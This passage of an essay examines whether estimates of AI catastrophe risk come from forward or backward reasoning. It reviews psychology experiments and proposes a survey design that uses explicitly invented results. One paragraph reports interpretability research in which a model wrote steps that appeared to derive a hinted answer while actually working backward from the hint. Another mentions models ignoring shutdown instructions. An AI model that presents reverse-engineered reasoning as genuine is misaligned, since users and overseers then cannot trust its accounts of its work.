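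American Psychological Association's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001) describes how Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo applied the method to mock trials. They first showed participants a 20-minute video, made for jurors in Wisconsin, that warned against hasty conclusions. Among the students, 126 of whom read a civil case and 122 a criminal one, 75% distorted the evidence to some degree. Among 148 prospective jurors at a courthouse, 85% did, and their average distortion was about twice as large. Distortion also grew with participants' confidence in the side they currently favored. Carlson and Russo suspect that the jurors held stronger prior beliefs than the students. If so, people with long experience of the AI debate may distort new evidence more than newcomers do.

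Lawsuits and restaurants offer a choice between two options, whereas a catastrophe estimate is a single number. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007), in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*, extended the approach to judgments of one option. Russo (2018), in *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion*, describes a study even closer to estimating catastrophe risk, in which participants revised the probability that a resort hotel would fail. After each item of evidence, they reported its weight and their new probability. They too judged the weight partly by which way they were leaning. Forecasters of AI risk could easily report the same two numbers.

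The control group would be the difficult part. A pessimist who finds a failed safety test more alarming than the control group does may be distorting it, or may know about four similar failures that the control group hasn't heard of. One remedy is to use a fictional technology. Another is to compare people with themselves, by having them rate every item before they start forming an estimate. But this comparison may remove the very thing it is meant to measure. According to Russo, an experiment by Carlson and Pearo cut distortion almost to zero by giving people each item outside the context of the decision first. (Holyoak and Simon's students also gave ratings in advance and still shifted, probably because the disguised arguments concerned other companies, so nobody had a previous answer to stick to.)

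That side effect is useful to anyone trying to form a sound estimate. Before she knows the result of a shutdown test, a forecaster could write down how much a pass or a fail would matter. Other remedies have done less well. In one study, paying people for accuracy increased distortion, apparently because it put them in a good mood. *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons* reports that holding professionals accountable for their decisions reduced distortion somewhat among salespeople but not among auditors. Groups showed no distortion as long as some members favoured each side. When everyone leaned the same way, Russo writes, distortion rose well above the level for individuals, which is a worry for any office or online forum where nearly everybody agrees about AI risk.

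### Written premises, hidden totals and dated logs

The simplest record that people who publish estimates could keep is a dated list of every premise's probability, written before they multiply. If the product looks wrong, they can still change a probability, but they keep the original and note the reason for the change. Such a record would have helped readers judge Robins's three correction factors.

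A website could enforce this by hiding the product of the probabilities until the user has submitted all of them. Users could still estimate it roughly as they go, so the site might ask for the chance that some premises are false, such as the chance that alignment turns out *not* to be difficult. It can't shuffle the premises, because each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Particle physicists use a similar precaution called blind analysis, in which they settle their methods before looking at the result.

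An experiment could also test the effect of hiding the total. Everyone gives a direct estimate, and a month later everyone fills in the premises, with a randomly chosen half seeing a running product. Suppose the products typically differ from the earlier direct estimates by a factor of 5 when the total is hidden, but only by a factor of 1.5 when it is visible. People must then be using the visible total to adjust their premises. A shared disposition can't explain the difference, since random assignment gives both groups the same mix of dispositions. Finding no difference would be much less informative, because people may adjust their premises even without seeing a total. Holyoak and Simon's students had no total to look at, and their ratings still converged.

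A revision log extends the record over months or years. This one uses Carlsmith's premises and begins from his 5%:

| Date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 10:00 | Premise 3 (alignment difficulty) from 40% to 55% | A promising method failed |
| 3 March, 10:20 | Total from 5% to 7% | Multiplied again |
| 9 June | Total from 7% to 4% | A panel he trusts published 2% |
| 11 June | Premise 5 (disempowerment) from 40% to 23% | "Institutions will probably react in time" |

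In March he revised the premise and then the total, but in June he revised the total first and found a premise to account for it two days later. Without the dates, a reader would see only a consistent set of numbers and a sensible remark about institutions.

The log records the order in which he wrote things down, which may differ from the order in which he thought of them. He might have decided on 7% before looking for a premise to change, even if he logged the premise first. A short gap between entries is therefore weak evidence of which came first. If he logged a new total and changed no premise for two days, that is stronger evidence that the total came first, especially if he had to give a reason for each entry when he made it.

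Memory is a poor substitute for a written record. Holyoak and Simon asked some students to recall their first ratings about half an hour after giving them. Those who had decided for Smith remembered an average of −0.81, but their actual average was −0.34. Those who had decided for Quest erred in the other direction. The students' current opinions predicted the ratings they remembered better than their original ratings did. Someone who says "I've always thought alignment was the hard part" may likewise be sincerely misremembering what they used to think.

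### What people can report about their own reasoning

In a think-aloud study, people say whatever comes to mind as they work. A forecaster might say, "That comes to 12%, which is too high, so maybe I was harsh on premise 4." Such a remark would be direct evidence of backward inference that a questionnaire would probably miss. The recording could equally show her working out a premise from a test result and only then considering its effect on the total. Even if she never mentions the total while choosing her premises, it may have influenced her.

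The classic evidence for this caution comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the experimenters suggested that position had affected their choice.

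Another of their studies is even closer to the question about AI estimates. Students watched one of two versions of an interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent, and he was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the cold version disliked his accent, appearance and mannerisms more, although these were the same in both. They said these features had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike of him had lowered their opinion of the features.

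People don't seem to notice their own information distortion. When experimenters explained it to participants who had just made a decision, their guesses about how much they had distorted the evidence were almost uncorrelated with the measured amount, according to Russo. So a forecaster's assurance that she did not start from the conclusion is weak evidence, even if she is being honest.

This criticism applies less to think-aloud reports than to explanations given afterwards. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report fairly accurately what they are attending to at the moment, but become less reliable when someone asks them why they did something. An experimenter should therefore ask forecasters to keep talking and wait until the end to ask for reasons. Some participants should also work in silence, to check whether talking aloud changes the estimates.

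Researchers can trace a language model's reasoning in more detail than a person's, because no brain scan shows which belief a person used to arrive at another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a test in which Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation it couldn't do, involving the cosine of a large number, and a hint that the answer might be 4. The model wrote out steps that appeared to lead to 4. When the researchers traced which internal features had influenced which, they found that it had worked backward from the hint, calculating that the cosine had to be 0.8 for the final multiplication by 5 to give 4. The tracing relies on a simplified copy of the model, and the team got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

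## Telling sound revision from motivated reasoning

Suppose an experiment shows that a woman lowered the probabilities she assigned to the premises because her catastrophe estimate was low. She reasoned backward, but she may have been right to. If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises must be false, an inference called *modus tollens*. Similarly, if a set of premises together guarantees a catastrophe, the catastrophe is at least as probable as all the premises being true. Anyone with good grounds for an estimate of 2% therefore has equally good grounds for thinking that the premises have at most a 2% chance of all being true.

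### Rejecting premises because of where they lead

The philosopher G. E. Moore answered sceptics by reasoning backward. The sceptic starts from assumptions about knowledge and concludes that Moore doesn't know there is a pencil in front of him. Moore replied that he was more certain of the pencil than of any of the sceptic's assumptions, so he could reject the argument before finding the faulty assumption.

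In a 2005 paper on Moore's reply, Thomas Kelly defended keeping our judgments about particular cases when general principles conflict with them. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* opposes both Kelly's view and Moore's idea that common sense is more plausible than philosophical claims. In *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, Pickavance (2011) argues that Kelly's critique of scepticism fails.

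Even if Kelly is right, a catastrophe estimate is very different from Moore's belief about his pencil, because nobody can see that the risk is 2%. Kelly's preference for particular cases doesn't help much either, because Carlsmith's premises are also mostly about particular developments. But with catastrophe estimates too, a person can sometimes judge the conclusion better than the premises that lead to it.

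People on both sides of the AI debate argue like this. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was the reader who told Carlsmith that 95% was "an awful lot of confidence". He commented two days after Carlsmith posted his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. Bensinger objected to the total first, though he worried that it might be rude to call the conclusion of a careful analysis wrong without offering an equally detailed one. As Carlsmith understood him, Bensinger thought catastrophe was the default outcome, so an analysis that ended at 5% probably had a flawed method.

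Carlsmith was open to 5% being too low, but he didn't find the objection forceful by itself. He imagined Bob, who has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. The world looks the same whether Bob's next prediction will be right or wrong, and we should still bet against him.

Nate Soares also began with the overall estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he calls Carlsmith's 5% "much too low", then tries to pinpoint where they disagree. This is a sensible next step because modus tollens shows that a premise is wrong but not which one.

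An online discussion of why people dismiss AI risk includes an example from an optimist. A former sceptic recalled finding the arguments for the risk pretty convincing and having no coherent argument against it, but thinking the conclusion sounded silly. The sceptic would fall back on the point that people in the 1800s had expected electricity to raise the dead. Robins did something similar with his 37.5%. Sounding silly is some evidence against a conclusion, because most predictions that sound like science fiction have been false, but a bomb that could destroy a city also sounded like science fiction until 1945.

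### Dividing the gap between the numbers

How much should someone revise their premises when the total they imply seems implausible? Suppose a woman starts with the same premises as the man who read about failed alignment methods. She puts a 50% chance on alignment being difficult and a 60% chance on catastrophe if it is, which together imply a 30% chance of catastrophe. Her direct estimate, formed earlier from other evidence, is 2%. The two figures differ by a factor of 15, so she has to change at least one of her estimates.

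When two measurements conflict, a standard remedy is to adjust each in proportion to its uncertainty, expressed as its *variance* (the square of the standard deviation). For probabilities that multiply, this is easiest with logarithms. If each premise has a variance of 0.25 in natural logarithms and the direct estimate has a variance of 1, each premise could easily be off by a factor of about 1.6 and the direct estimate by a factor of about 2.7.

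The variances add up to 1.5. Each premise therefore absorbs 0.25/1.5, or one-sixth, of the gap, and the direct estimate absorbs the other two-thirds:

premise 1 = 50% / 15^(1/6) = 50% / 1.57 = 32%

premise 2 = 60% / 15^(1/6) = 60% / 1.57 = 38%

estimate = 2% × 15^(2/3) = 2% × 6.08 = 12%

The numbers now agree, since 0.32 × 0.38 is 0.12. She has reasoned in both directions at once, because her premises raised her estimate and her estimate lowered her premises. The result depends heavily on how firm she takes the direct estimate to be:

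| The direct estimate could easily be off by | Variance | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A factor of 7.4 | 4 | 43% | 52% | 22% |
| A factor of 2.7 | 1 | 32% | 38% | 12% |
| A factor of 1.4 | 0.1 | 16% | 19% | 3% |
| Nothing | 0 | 13% | 15% | 2% |

The arithmetic is sound in every row. When she lowers the first premise to 13%, a critic can fault her only for treating a guess about the future as certain, not for reasoning backward.

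The same goes for a pessimist who starts with the same premises and a direct estimate of 60%. With the original variances, his premises rise to 56% and 67% and his estimate falls to 38%. If he treats the 60% as certain, the premises rise to 71% and 85%. (The method breaks down for very high totals. Someone certain of 90% would have to raise the second premise to 104%, so logarithms of the odds work better there.)

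The dispute is therefore about how firmly to hold a direct estimate. In his reply to Bensinger, Carlsmith described evidence that would have made him more worried without bearing on any particular premise. One example was a large, established body of experts who reached a much higher estimate using models as good as those of climate science. Another was a group with a record of predicting such catastrophes decades ahead. An optimist who holds firmly to 2% needs evidence of comparable quality, and I doubt that either side has it.

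People often struggle even to say what their direct estimate is based on. In another online exchange, an optimist started from a very low probability of doom and counted all the weaker arguments for doom together as one bit of evidence, which doubles the odds. A reader asked him to imagine arguing with someone who starts at 50%. One bit moves a person who starts at 1% to about 2% and a person who starts at 50% to 67%, so the two can agree completely about the arguments and still be 65 points apart.

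The calculation also assumes that the direct estimate and the premises have separate sources of error. If she got her 2% by thinking loosely about alignment, it partly repeats what her premises already include, and she should give it less weight. A worse mistake is to use the same gut feeling twice. After moving to 12%, she may still feel that the answer is 2% and run the calculation again. The second round gives her premises of 24% and 28% and an estimate of 7%, and further rounds bring her closer to 2%, even though she has learned nothing new since the first.

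### Whether rationalization can be useful

The psychologist Fiery Cushman defends even reasoning that looks less respectable than this. In *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), he considers people who act first and then invent beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible. Their account of why they acted is false. But the instincts, habits and social norms behind much of what we do often contain useful information that we never put into words. By asking what would have justified the action, a person can turn some of that information into explicit beliefs and use it in later reasoning.

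A man might avoid a certain path at night because his neighbours do. When someone asks him why, he says it is badly lit. That wasn't his reason, but it may well be true, and it could help him choose a path in another town.

A gut feeling about AI might work the same way. An engineer who has watched dozens of projects fail may feel that alignment will go badly, and the premises she invents to explain this feeling may reflect what she learned from those projects. An economist who has seen many predictions of disaster fail may have an equally informative feeling that things will be fine.

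However, Cushman's argument works best where experience has corrected the instinct or habit. People who walked down dangerous paths got hurt, and their neighbours noticed. Nobody has had such feedback on human extinction, so any reliability in a feeling about it must come from experience with other things, such as software projects or past predictions. People disagree about how well that experience transfers to AI. Even if the feeling is informative, the premises a person derives from it add no evidence until she checks them separately.

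### Why a biased reaction need not have a motive

It is still unjustified to lower the probability of a premise because one wants to. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Ziva Kunda, 1990) gives the standard account of how desires affect reasoning. Kunda distinguished wanting to reach an accurate conclusion from wanting to reach a particular one. People who want a particular conclusion also want to see themselves as objective, so they can't simply believe it. They search their memories for supporting facts and choose rules of inference that favour the conclusion, and they accept it only if the resulting case would convince an impartial observer. On this account, evidence limits what people can persuade themselves of. For example, someone who wants the risk to be 1% may be able to argue herself down to that from 10%, but not from 90%.

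Kunda had earlier asked students to read an article claiming that caffeine endangers women's health. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little, but there was no such difference among men. This is good evidence of motivated reasoning because, if heavy coffee drinkers were sceptical simply because they knew more about coffee, the men who drank a lot of it should have been sceptical too.

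Most evidence for motivated reasoning lacks such a comparison. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half in favour of capital punishment and half against. Each student read about two studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. Both sides thought the study that supported their view was better conducted, and both reported holding that view more strongly afterwards.

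It is tempting to conclude that the students believed what they wanted to believe. But judging a study by its result can be reasonable. Suppose an optimist gives a 10% chance that an alignment method will fail, and a pessimist gives 90%. Both read that it failed a test. They agree that the testers were equally likely to be careful, in which case the result is always right, or sloppy, in which case it is right half the time. The probability that the testers were careful is then

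optimist: (0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.50) = 17%

pessimist: (0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50) = 64%

The optimist calls the test sloppy and the pessimist admires it, though neither wants a particular result. In 1993, Jonathan Koehler found this pattern among scientists, who rated research reports as better when the results agreed with their prior beliefs. His Bayesian analysis suggested that the pattern might be defensible.

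This doesn't explain everything that Lord and his colleagues found. In the example, the news makes both people more worried, moving the optimist from 10% to 25% and the pessimist from 90% to 96%. An equally good test with the opposite result would return both to where they started. The students, however, said they had moved apart. Motivated reasoning could explain this, but so could disagreement about what a finding means, like Kim and Ume's disagreement about an AI that copies itself. The students were also reporting their own change of mind, which people tend to remember badly.

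Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made a more general criticism in 2020. In a typical study of political bias, experimenters randomly give people information that either suits their party or doesn't, and treat the difference in reactions as the effect of party loyalty. But people in different parties also start with different factual beliefs, so information that suits someone's party usually also fits what they already thought. Random assignment therefore changes both the political appeal of the information and its fit with prior beliefs. A study that showed good and bad news to AI optimists and pessimists would have the same problem. Fitting premises to a conclusion also doesn't prove a motive, since Holyoak and Simon's students did it when considering a lawsuit in which they had nothing at stake.

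### A message with nothing to learn from

The economist Michael Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, found a way round the problem by comparing each piece of news with the participant's own belief. One of his questions gave the US murder rate for 2008, which was 54 per million, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. It works like this:

1. The participant gives the number that she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. This is the median of her beliefs, say 60.
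2. The computer randomly picks one of two sources. Messages from "True News" are always right, and messages from "Fake News" are always wrong.
3. She reads that the answer is greater than 60, or that it is less than 60, without learning which source the message came from.
4. She states the probability that it came from True News, and an accurate answer improves her chance of a $10 bonus.

Suppose she reads "greater than 60" and thinks the two sources are equally likely. Over 100 rounds, she should expect 50 messages from True News, and 25 of them should read "greater" because the answer is above 60. She should also expect 50 from Fake News, and 25 of those should read "greater" because the answer is *below* 60. Half of the "greater" messages therefore come from True News, and the same is true of the "less" messages, so a Bayesian's trust stays at 50% whichever message she gets.

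It doesn't matter how extreme a person's opinion is. A Republican who thinks that crime soared under Obama might guess 90, and he would then get a message that the answer is either greater or less than 90. His guess already reflects everything he believes about crime. If he still trusts "greater than 90" more than "less than 90", his existing belief can't be the reason, and the likely explanation is that he prefers one of the answers.

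Thaler ran the experiment online with 987 Americans who passed his attention checks, using nine political topics, including climate change, gun laws and racial discrimination. Participants rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The effect appeared on eight of the nine topics and was larger among strong partisans. Trust in messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, was between the two, so people trusted welcome news too much and unwelcome news too little. A preregistered replication a year later gave the same main results.

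Participants also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on political topics. This follows from the design, because a false message always pushes people further in the direction of their existing error, and their errors tend to lie on the side they prefer.

A bias of 9 points is moderate, roughly equivalent to multiplying the odds that a welcome message is true by 1.2 and dividing the odds for an unwelcome one by the same amount. If people judged evidence about AI with the same bias, this bias alone would move someone from 30% to 2% only after about 17 pieces of evidence, all biased in the same direction. Motive alone is therefore a poor explanation for a large change of view after one or two articles, but a plausible contributor over years of reading.

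Motivated reasoning could have a larger effect on people who pick one explanation instead of weighing several. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) models motivated reasoning as a distortion of the information a person perceives, and distinguishes people who adopt whichever model fits best from Bayesians, who shift weight between models. Suppose the evidence favours "alignment is difficult" over "alignment is manageable" by 1.2 to 1, but an optimist's wishful thinking reduces this ratio by a factor of 1.5, so the evidence appears to favour "alignment is manageable" by 1.25 to 1. A Bayesian who began undecided ends at 44% for difficult alignment instead of 55%. Someone who adopts the best-fitting model fully rejects difficult alignment instead of fully accepting it.

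### Doubts about the design

The design depends on people reporting their true medians, and a small error in those reports would be enough to produce the result. If a participant thinks there is a 54.5% chance that the answer is above her stated guess, Bayesian reasoning alone would lead her to give a "greater" message a 54.5% chance of being true and a "less" message 45.5%, a gap of 9 points without any motivated reasoning.

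Most kinds of error don't create this problem, because they don't favour a party. Some participants may have given their mean instead of their median, for example, but Thaler found similar results when their guess was exactly halfway between their upper and lower bounds. Participants could also have misreported their guesses on purpose to make the later question easier, but they did no better or worse in the first round, when they didn't know that question was coming.

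Correcting a first guess could be mistaken for motivated reasoning only if the guess leaned away from the party's preferred answer. Thaler considers whether people guess hastily, see the question again on the next page, think harder and move towards their party's view. He replies that they spent no longer on welcome messages than on unwelcome ones (14.6 and 14.8 seconds). I don't think this settles it, since people could think again for the same length of time after both kinds of message. A better check would be to show everyone the question a second time and let them revise their guess before any message arrives.

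Half of the participants gave a second guess after the message, and they moved towards their party's answer more readily than away from it. This suggests that they really trusted the welcome news more. Cheering for their party with answers they didn't believe is a weaker explanation, because someone who only wanted to make a statement could have done so in the first guess.

Paying people for accuracy can also distort the beliefs they report when they have a stake in the outcome. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) warns that apparent motivated beliefs may partly be measurement error for this reason. An engineer whose shares will collapse if AI proves dangerous would value ten dollars more in that world, so she might bet on danger as insurance and look more worried than she is. The distortion was probably small in Thaler's experiment, where few people's income depended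 on the murder rate, but it could be larger for people who work in AI.

### The same test with questions about AI

An AI version needs numerical questions with answers that participants don't know but the experimenter does. For example:

- In what percentage of 200 test runs did a particular model ignore an instruction to shut down?
- What percentage of planted errors did one AI system find when it checked another's work?
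- Out of 100 machine-learning researchers in a new survey, how many put the risk of extinction at 10% or more?

The experimenter should use unpublished results, because safety researchers will remember published ones. Participants would also answer neutral questions and gloomy ones unrelated to AI, such as how many bridges failed an inspection.

People often confuse hoping that the world is safe with wanting to be right, and the shutdown question could separate the two motives. If participants hope that the world is safe, both optimists and pessimists should be more willing to believe that the model ignored fewer instructions than they guessed. If they want their own side to be right, optimists should still find that message more believable, but pessimists should be more willing to believe that the model ignored more instructions than they guessed, since they may dread a catastrophe and still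 enjoy reading that they were right about one.

The study would need fewer than a thousand people. Thaler's standard error came from 7,902 answers. If answers about AI vary about as much as those did, 60 people answering ten questions each would give a standard error of about 2 points, small enough to detect a 9-point gap. Comparing the two camps would take a few times as many people.

A positive result would show that people's wishes affect which facts about AI they believe, but not that their catastrophe estimates came from those wishes. Thaler's design can't separate how strongly people want an answer from how easily that desire affects their judgment, so a small gap could mean either that their wishes are weak or that they are good at keeping them from affecting their judgment.

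### The motives people allege

Each side accuses the other of reasoning for money. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen divided people who call for restrictions on AI into true believers and opportunists who would profit from regulation, and added that some of the believers are paid to be alarmed. Andreessen profits from AI companies, so the accusation applies equally to him. The experiments with debaters and lawsuits show that having a side to argue can bias beliefs, but not that it biased any particular person. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement that made Robins drop one of his correction factors, which is evidence against a simple link between salary and opinion.

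A more informative study would follow people who apply for jobs at AI companies and compare those who narrowly got an offer with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should start with similar views. If their estimates diverge afterwards, the job is a likely cause, although what people learn at work could also change their minds.

Concern for status may lower public estimates. In his exchange with Carlsmith, Bensinger complained that people in *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, had a record of publishing estimates that were too low because they didn't want to sound alarmist. He cited a 2017 summary by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that put the risk at 1% to 10%, although he believed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put it above 10%. Carlsmith replied that caution can also lead people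 to report numbers that are too high. If Bensinger was right, some of these authors may have published lower numbers than they believed, which would be a problem for surveys but not a bias in the authors' reasoning.

Another commenter in that discussion noticed that some published estimates clustered around 3% and those of safety researchers around 30%. Each group differed in the direction one would expect, since cautious authors protect their credibility with low numbers and people who choose to work on AI safety were already worried. The second explanation is a selection effect, which can occur without motivated reasoning. It also doesn't show which way to correct the researchers' estimates. If everyone's estimate is the truth plus random error, the people who enter the field will be those whose estimates were too high. But if some people are better at spotting danger early, they will enter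 the field first and be more accurate than the rest.

Group loyalty has the best experimental support of the alleged motives, because it is close to what Thaler measured. His participants favoured answers that supported their party, including unpleasant ones. Democrats, for instance, put more trust in news that racial discrimination was severe. It is unclear whether AI optimists and pessimists have become groups of this kind. Some of them share friends, employers and online forums, but few people have identified with a view on AI risk for as long as many Americans have with a party.

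Fear could lower or raise a person's estimate of AI risk. The women in Kunda's study discounted a threat to their own health, and an anxious person might dismiss AI risk in the same way. Other anxious people might read about it constantly and come to expect the worst. Because fear could explain both reactions, the explanation is hard to test unless someone predicts in advance who will react in which way.

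Hope seems to distort beliefs less than many people assume. In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), Thaler studied how more than 1,500 people reacted to good and bad news about topics such as cancer survival, infant mortality and other people's happiness. They showed no bias towards the good news, and the estimate was precise enough to make a sizeable effect unlikely. This counts against the idea that optimists give low estimates of catastrophe simply because they want humanity to survive. However, an AI catastrophe would also kill the optimist and her children, and the experiment didn't test news that personal.

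## Putting the tests together in one study

No published experiment on AI risk seems to have changed people's catastrophe estimates and their premises separately, although a research group may have registered one and not published it yet. The reading passages in Field's survey and the talk that Kestin and Soares studied argued for both together. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, but the aim was to find out which themes would mobilise the public. (Jobs and children did best, and existential risk did worst.)

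The closest thing to a premise manipulation with a control is an informal poll in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that…* In the main round, 500 people estimated the risk, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. Of these, 65% gave the same answer, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. One of the arguments was a decoy claiming only that AI might contribute substantially to making music, and participants rated it the third most compelling. The poll had no questions about premises, so nobody can tell whether people who changed their estimates had accepted a premise or were just answering a little differently the second time.

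### Three sessions

A research group could combine the earlier experiments like this:

1. In the first session, everyone gives a catastrophe estimate, probabilities for two premises, and answers about unrelated risks. A random half give the estimate before the premises, and the other half give it afterwards. Each person keeps the same order throughout.
2. A week later, a computer randomly assigns each person to see a forecasting panel's estimate (the conclusion manipulation), a report on alignment (the premise manipulation), both, or neither. Everyone then answers the questions again.
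3. A month after that, everyone answers once more, without any new material.

The questions could be:

- **Estimate:** "What is the probability that AI will cause human extinction before 2100?"
- **Alignment:** "Suppose companies build AI that is more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. What is the probability that they cannot reliably make it pursue the goals they intend?"
- **Institutions:** "Suppose some of these systems act against their makers' wishes. What is the probability that governments and companies react too slowly to stop them?"

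The first question mentions only extinction because vaguer outcomes confuse people. One reader of the AI Impacts poll objected that he couldn't answer a question about humanity being "substantially disempowered" without knowing what that meant.

The panel's estimate would be a single sentence without reasons, such as "A panel of 40 forecasters put this probability at 20%." The panel has to be real, so the experimenter would use whatever figure it produced. People who don't see the estimate would read a sentence about a rainfall forecast instead. The alignment report would describe a real, unpublished test of a safety method, and people who don't get it would read an equally long page about AI and music.

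A figure of 20% should raise the estimate of someone who starts at 1% and lower that of someone who starts at 60%. This may explain why the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates in the AI Impacts poll. A reader pointed out that the argument implied that experts put the risk at about 5%, while the participants' average was 24%. The experimenter should therefore count any movement toward 20% as positive. Optimists, who start below 20%, would read about a method that failed, and pessimists, who start above it, would read about one that worked. People already close to 20% would be of little use and could be left out. Both groups would get unwelcome news, so testing welcome news would require a second study.

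The experimenter should calculate changes from the answers themselves. Graham and Coppock (2021) found that people asked how much their attitude has changed often seem to report their current attitude instead.

### Why percentages fail near zero

A sceptic who goes from 0.1% to 0.2% has doubled her estimate, but an average in percentage points hardly registers it. One person who goes from 50% to 60% would count as much as a hundred such sceptics. The *log-odds* scale avoids this. It uses the natural logarithm of the odds:

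log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Change in estimate | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 0.41 |

Percentage points still matter for some purposes. Karger, who led FRI's 2022 tournament, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that expected damage is ten times as large at 3% as at 0.3%, whereas a policy that aims to keep a risk below 5% depends on the absolute level. Ratios are more useful for tracing inference, and at low probabilities a change in log-odds is almost exactly the log of the ratio between the two probabilities.

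An answer of 0% has log-odds of minus infinity, so the experimenter needs a rule for it. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* leaves out the zeros when combining forecasts from FRI's tournament, but here that would discard the most extreme optimists. A better rule is to offer "less than 1 in a million" as the lowest answer, count it as 1 in 2 million, and check that a different value wouldn't change the result.

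How people enter their answers also affects their estimates. In the AI Impacts poll, people gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons marked with ranges, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem acceptable. With a slider, more people raised their estimates and more lowered them, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. A text box that shows each answer in both forms (0.5%, or 1 in 200) would avoid these problems.

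### What people read into a sentence

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, told 3,080 Americans about an unnamed country developing nuclear weapons and varied whether it was a democracy. People who read about a democracy tended to think it was richer, whiter, more Christian and more likely to be an American ally, so if they were less willing to attack it, democracy might not have been the reason. Asking participants to treat the case as a general one, unrelated to any country in the news, didn't help.

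This experiment is meant to measure the inference from the panel's figure to the premises, whereas in a study of war such inferences are a flaw. The common remedy for them, stating the other facts in the text, would remove the effect here.

The experimenter only has to prevent inferences that bypass the estimate, such as "They're showing me this because they're worried." One way is to tell participants that a computer decided at random whether to show them a panel's figure, and to state the probability it used. When Dafoe and colleagues described a firm that allocated childcare places by lottery, without giving the chance of winning, people who had won a place still formed a different view of the firm from people who had lost. The researchers suspect that the missing probability was part of the reason.

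The alignment report needs more safeguards, because a reader who learns that a company's safety method failed may decide that companies are careless and raise the institutions premise directly. Saying that independent academics invented and tested the method would make this less likely.

### Invented results for four groups

Suppose the answers change as follows between the first two sessions. The changes are measured in standard deviations of the first-session answers on the log-odds scale. Positive numbers mean that optimists became more worried or pessimists less worried.

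| Group | Estimate | Alignment | Institutions | Unrelated risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Panel's figure only | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Alignment report only | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

The people who saw neither text moved by 0.05 because unusually high or low answers tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Subtracting their change from the other groups' changes leaves the effects of the panel's figure and the report. The next table compares these effects with what each account predicts, using the weights from the invented survey.

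| Effect | Result | Forward | Backward | Mixed | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's figure on alignment | 0.22 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Panel's figure on institutions | 0.22 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Report on estimate | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Report on institutions | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |

The panel's figure changed the premises, and the report changed the estimate. Pure forward inference can't explain the first effect, pure backward inference can't explain the second, and the disposition account can't explain either. The mixed account fits exactly, but only because these results come from that model, and real results would be messier.

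The panel's figure moved the estimate by 0.50 and each premise by 0.22, so the weight of the backward influence is 0.22 / 0.50 = 0.44. This assumes that the figure affected the premises only through the estimate.

In the group that received both texts, the effects on the estimate add up (0.50 + 0.17 = 0.67). Real participants might move less, because someone who assumes the panel already knew about the failed method shouldn't count it twice.

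Varying the order of the questions helps separate changes in belief from a wish to look consistent. Suppose the panel's figure moves the institutions premise by 0.30 among people who state their new total first and by 0.14 among people who start with the premises. The second group had not yet given a new total for their premises to match, so the 0.14 is better evidence of a change in belief. Mummolo and Peterson, in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, found that telling participants what the experimenter hoped to show didn't alter the results of five experiments with more than 12,000 people. That makes a wish to please the experimenter less of a concern, but people may still want to avoid contradicting themselves.

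The third session shows which changes last. If the estimate and the premises both return to their old levels, the two are probably still connected. If only the estimate returns, people may have found reasons for the new number and kept believing them after dropping the number. If the premises change only in the third session, the inference took longer than the second session allowed.

### When a frightening number looks like an inference

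Suppose the panel's figure moves the estimate by 0.50 and both premises by 0.35, while the alignment report doesn't change the estimate. Backward inference predicts exactly these results. But a figure of 20% might also frighten an optimist and make her gloomier about everything. In the disposition model from the invented survey, a 0.50 increase in gloom raises the estimate by 0.50 and each premise by 0.35.

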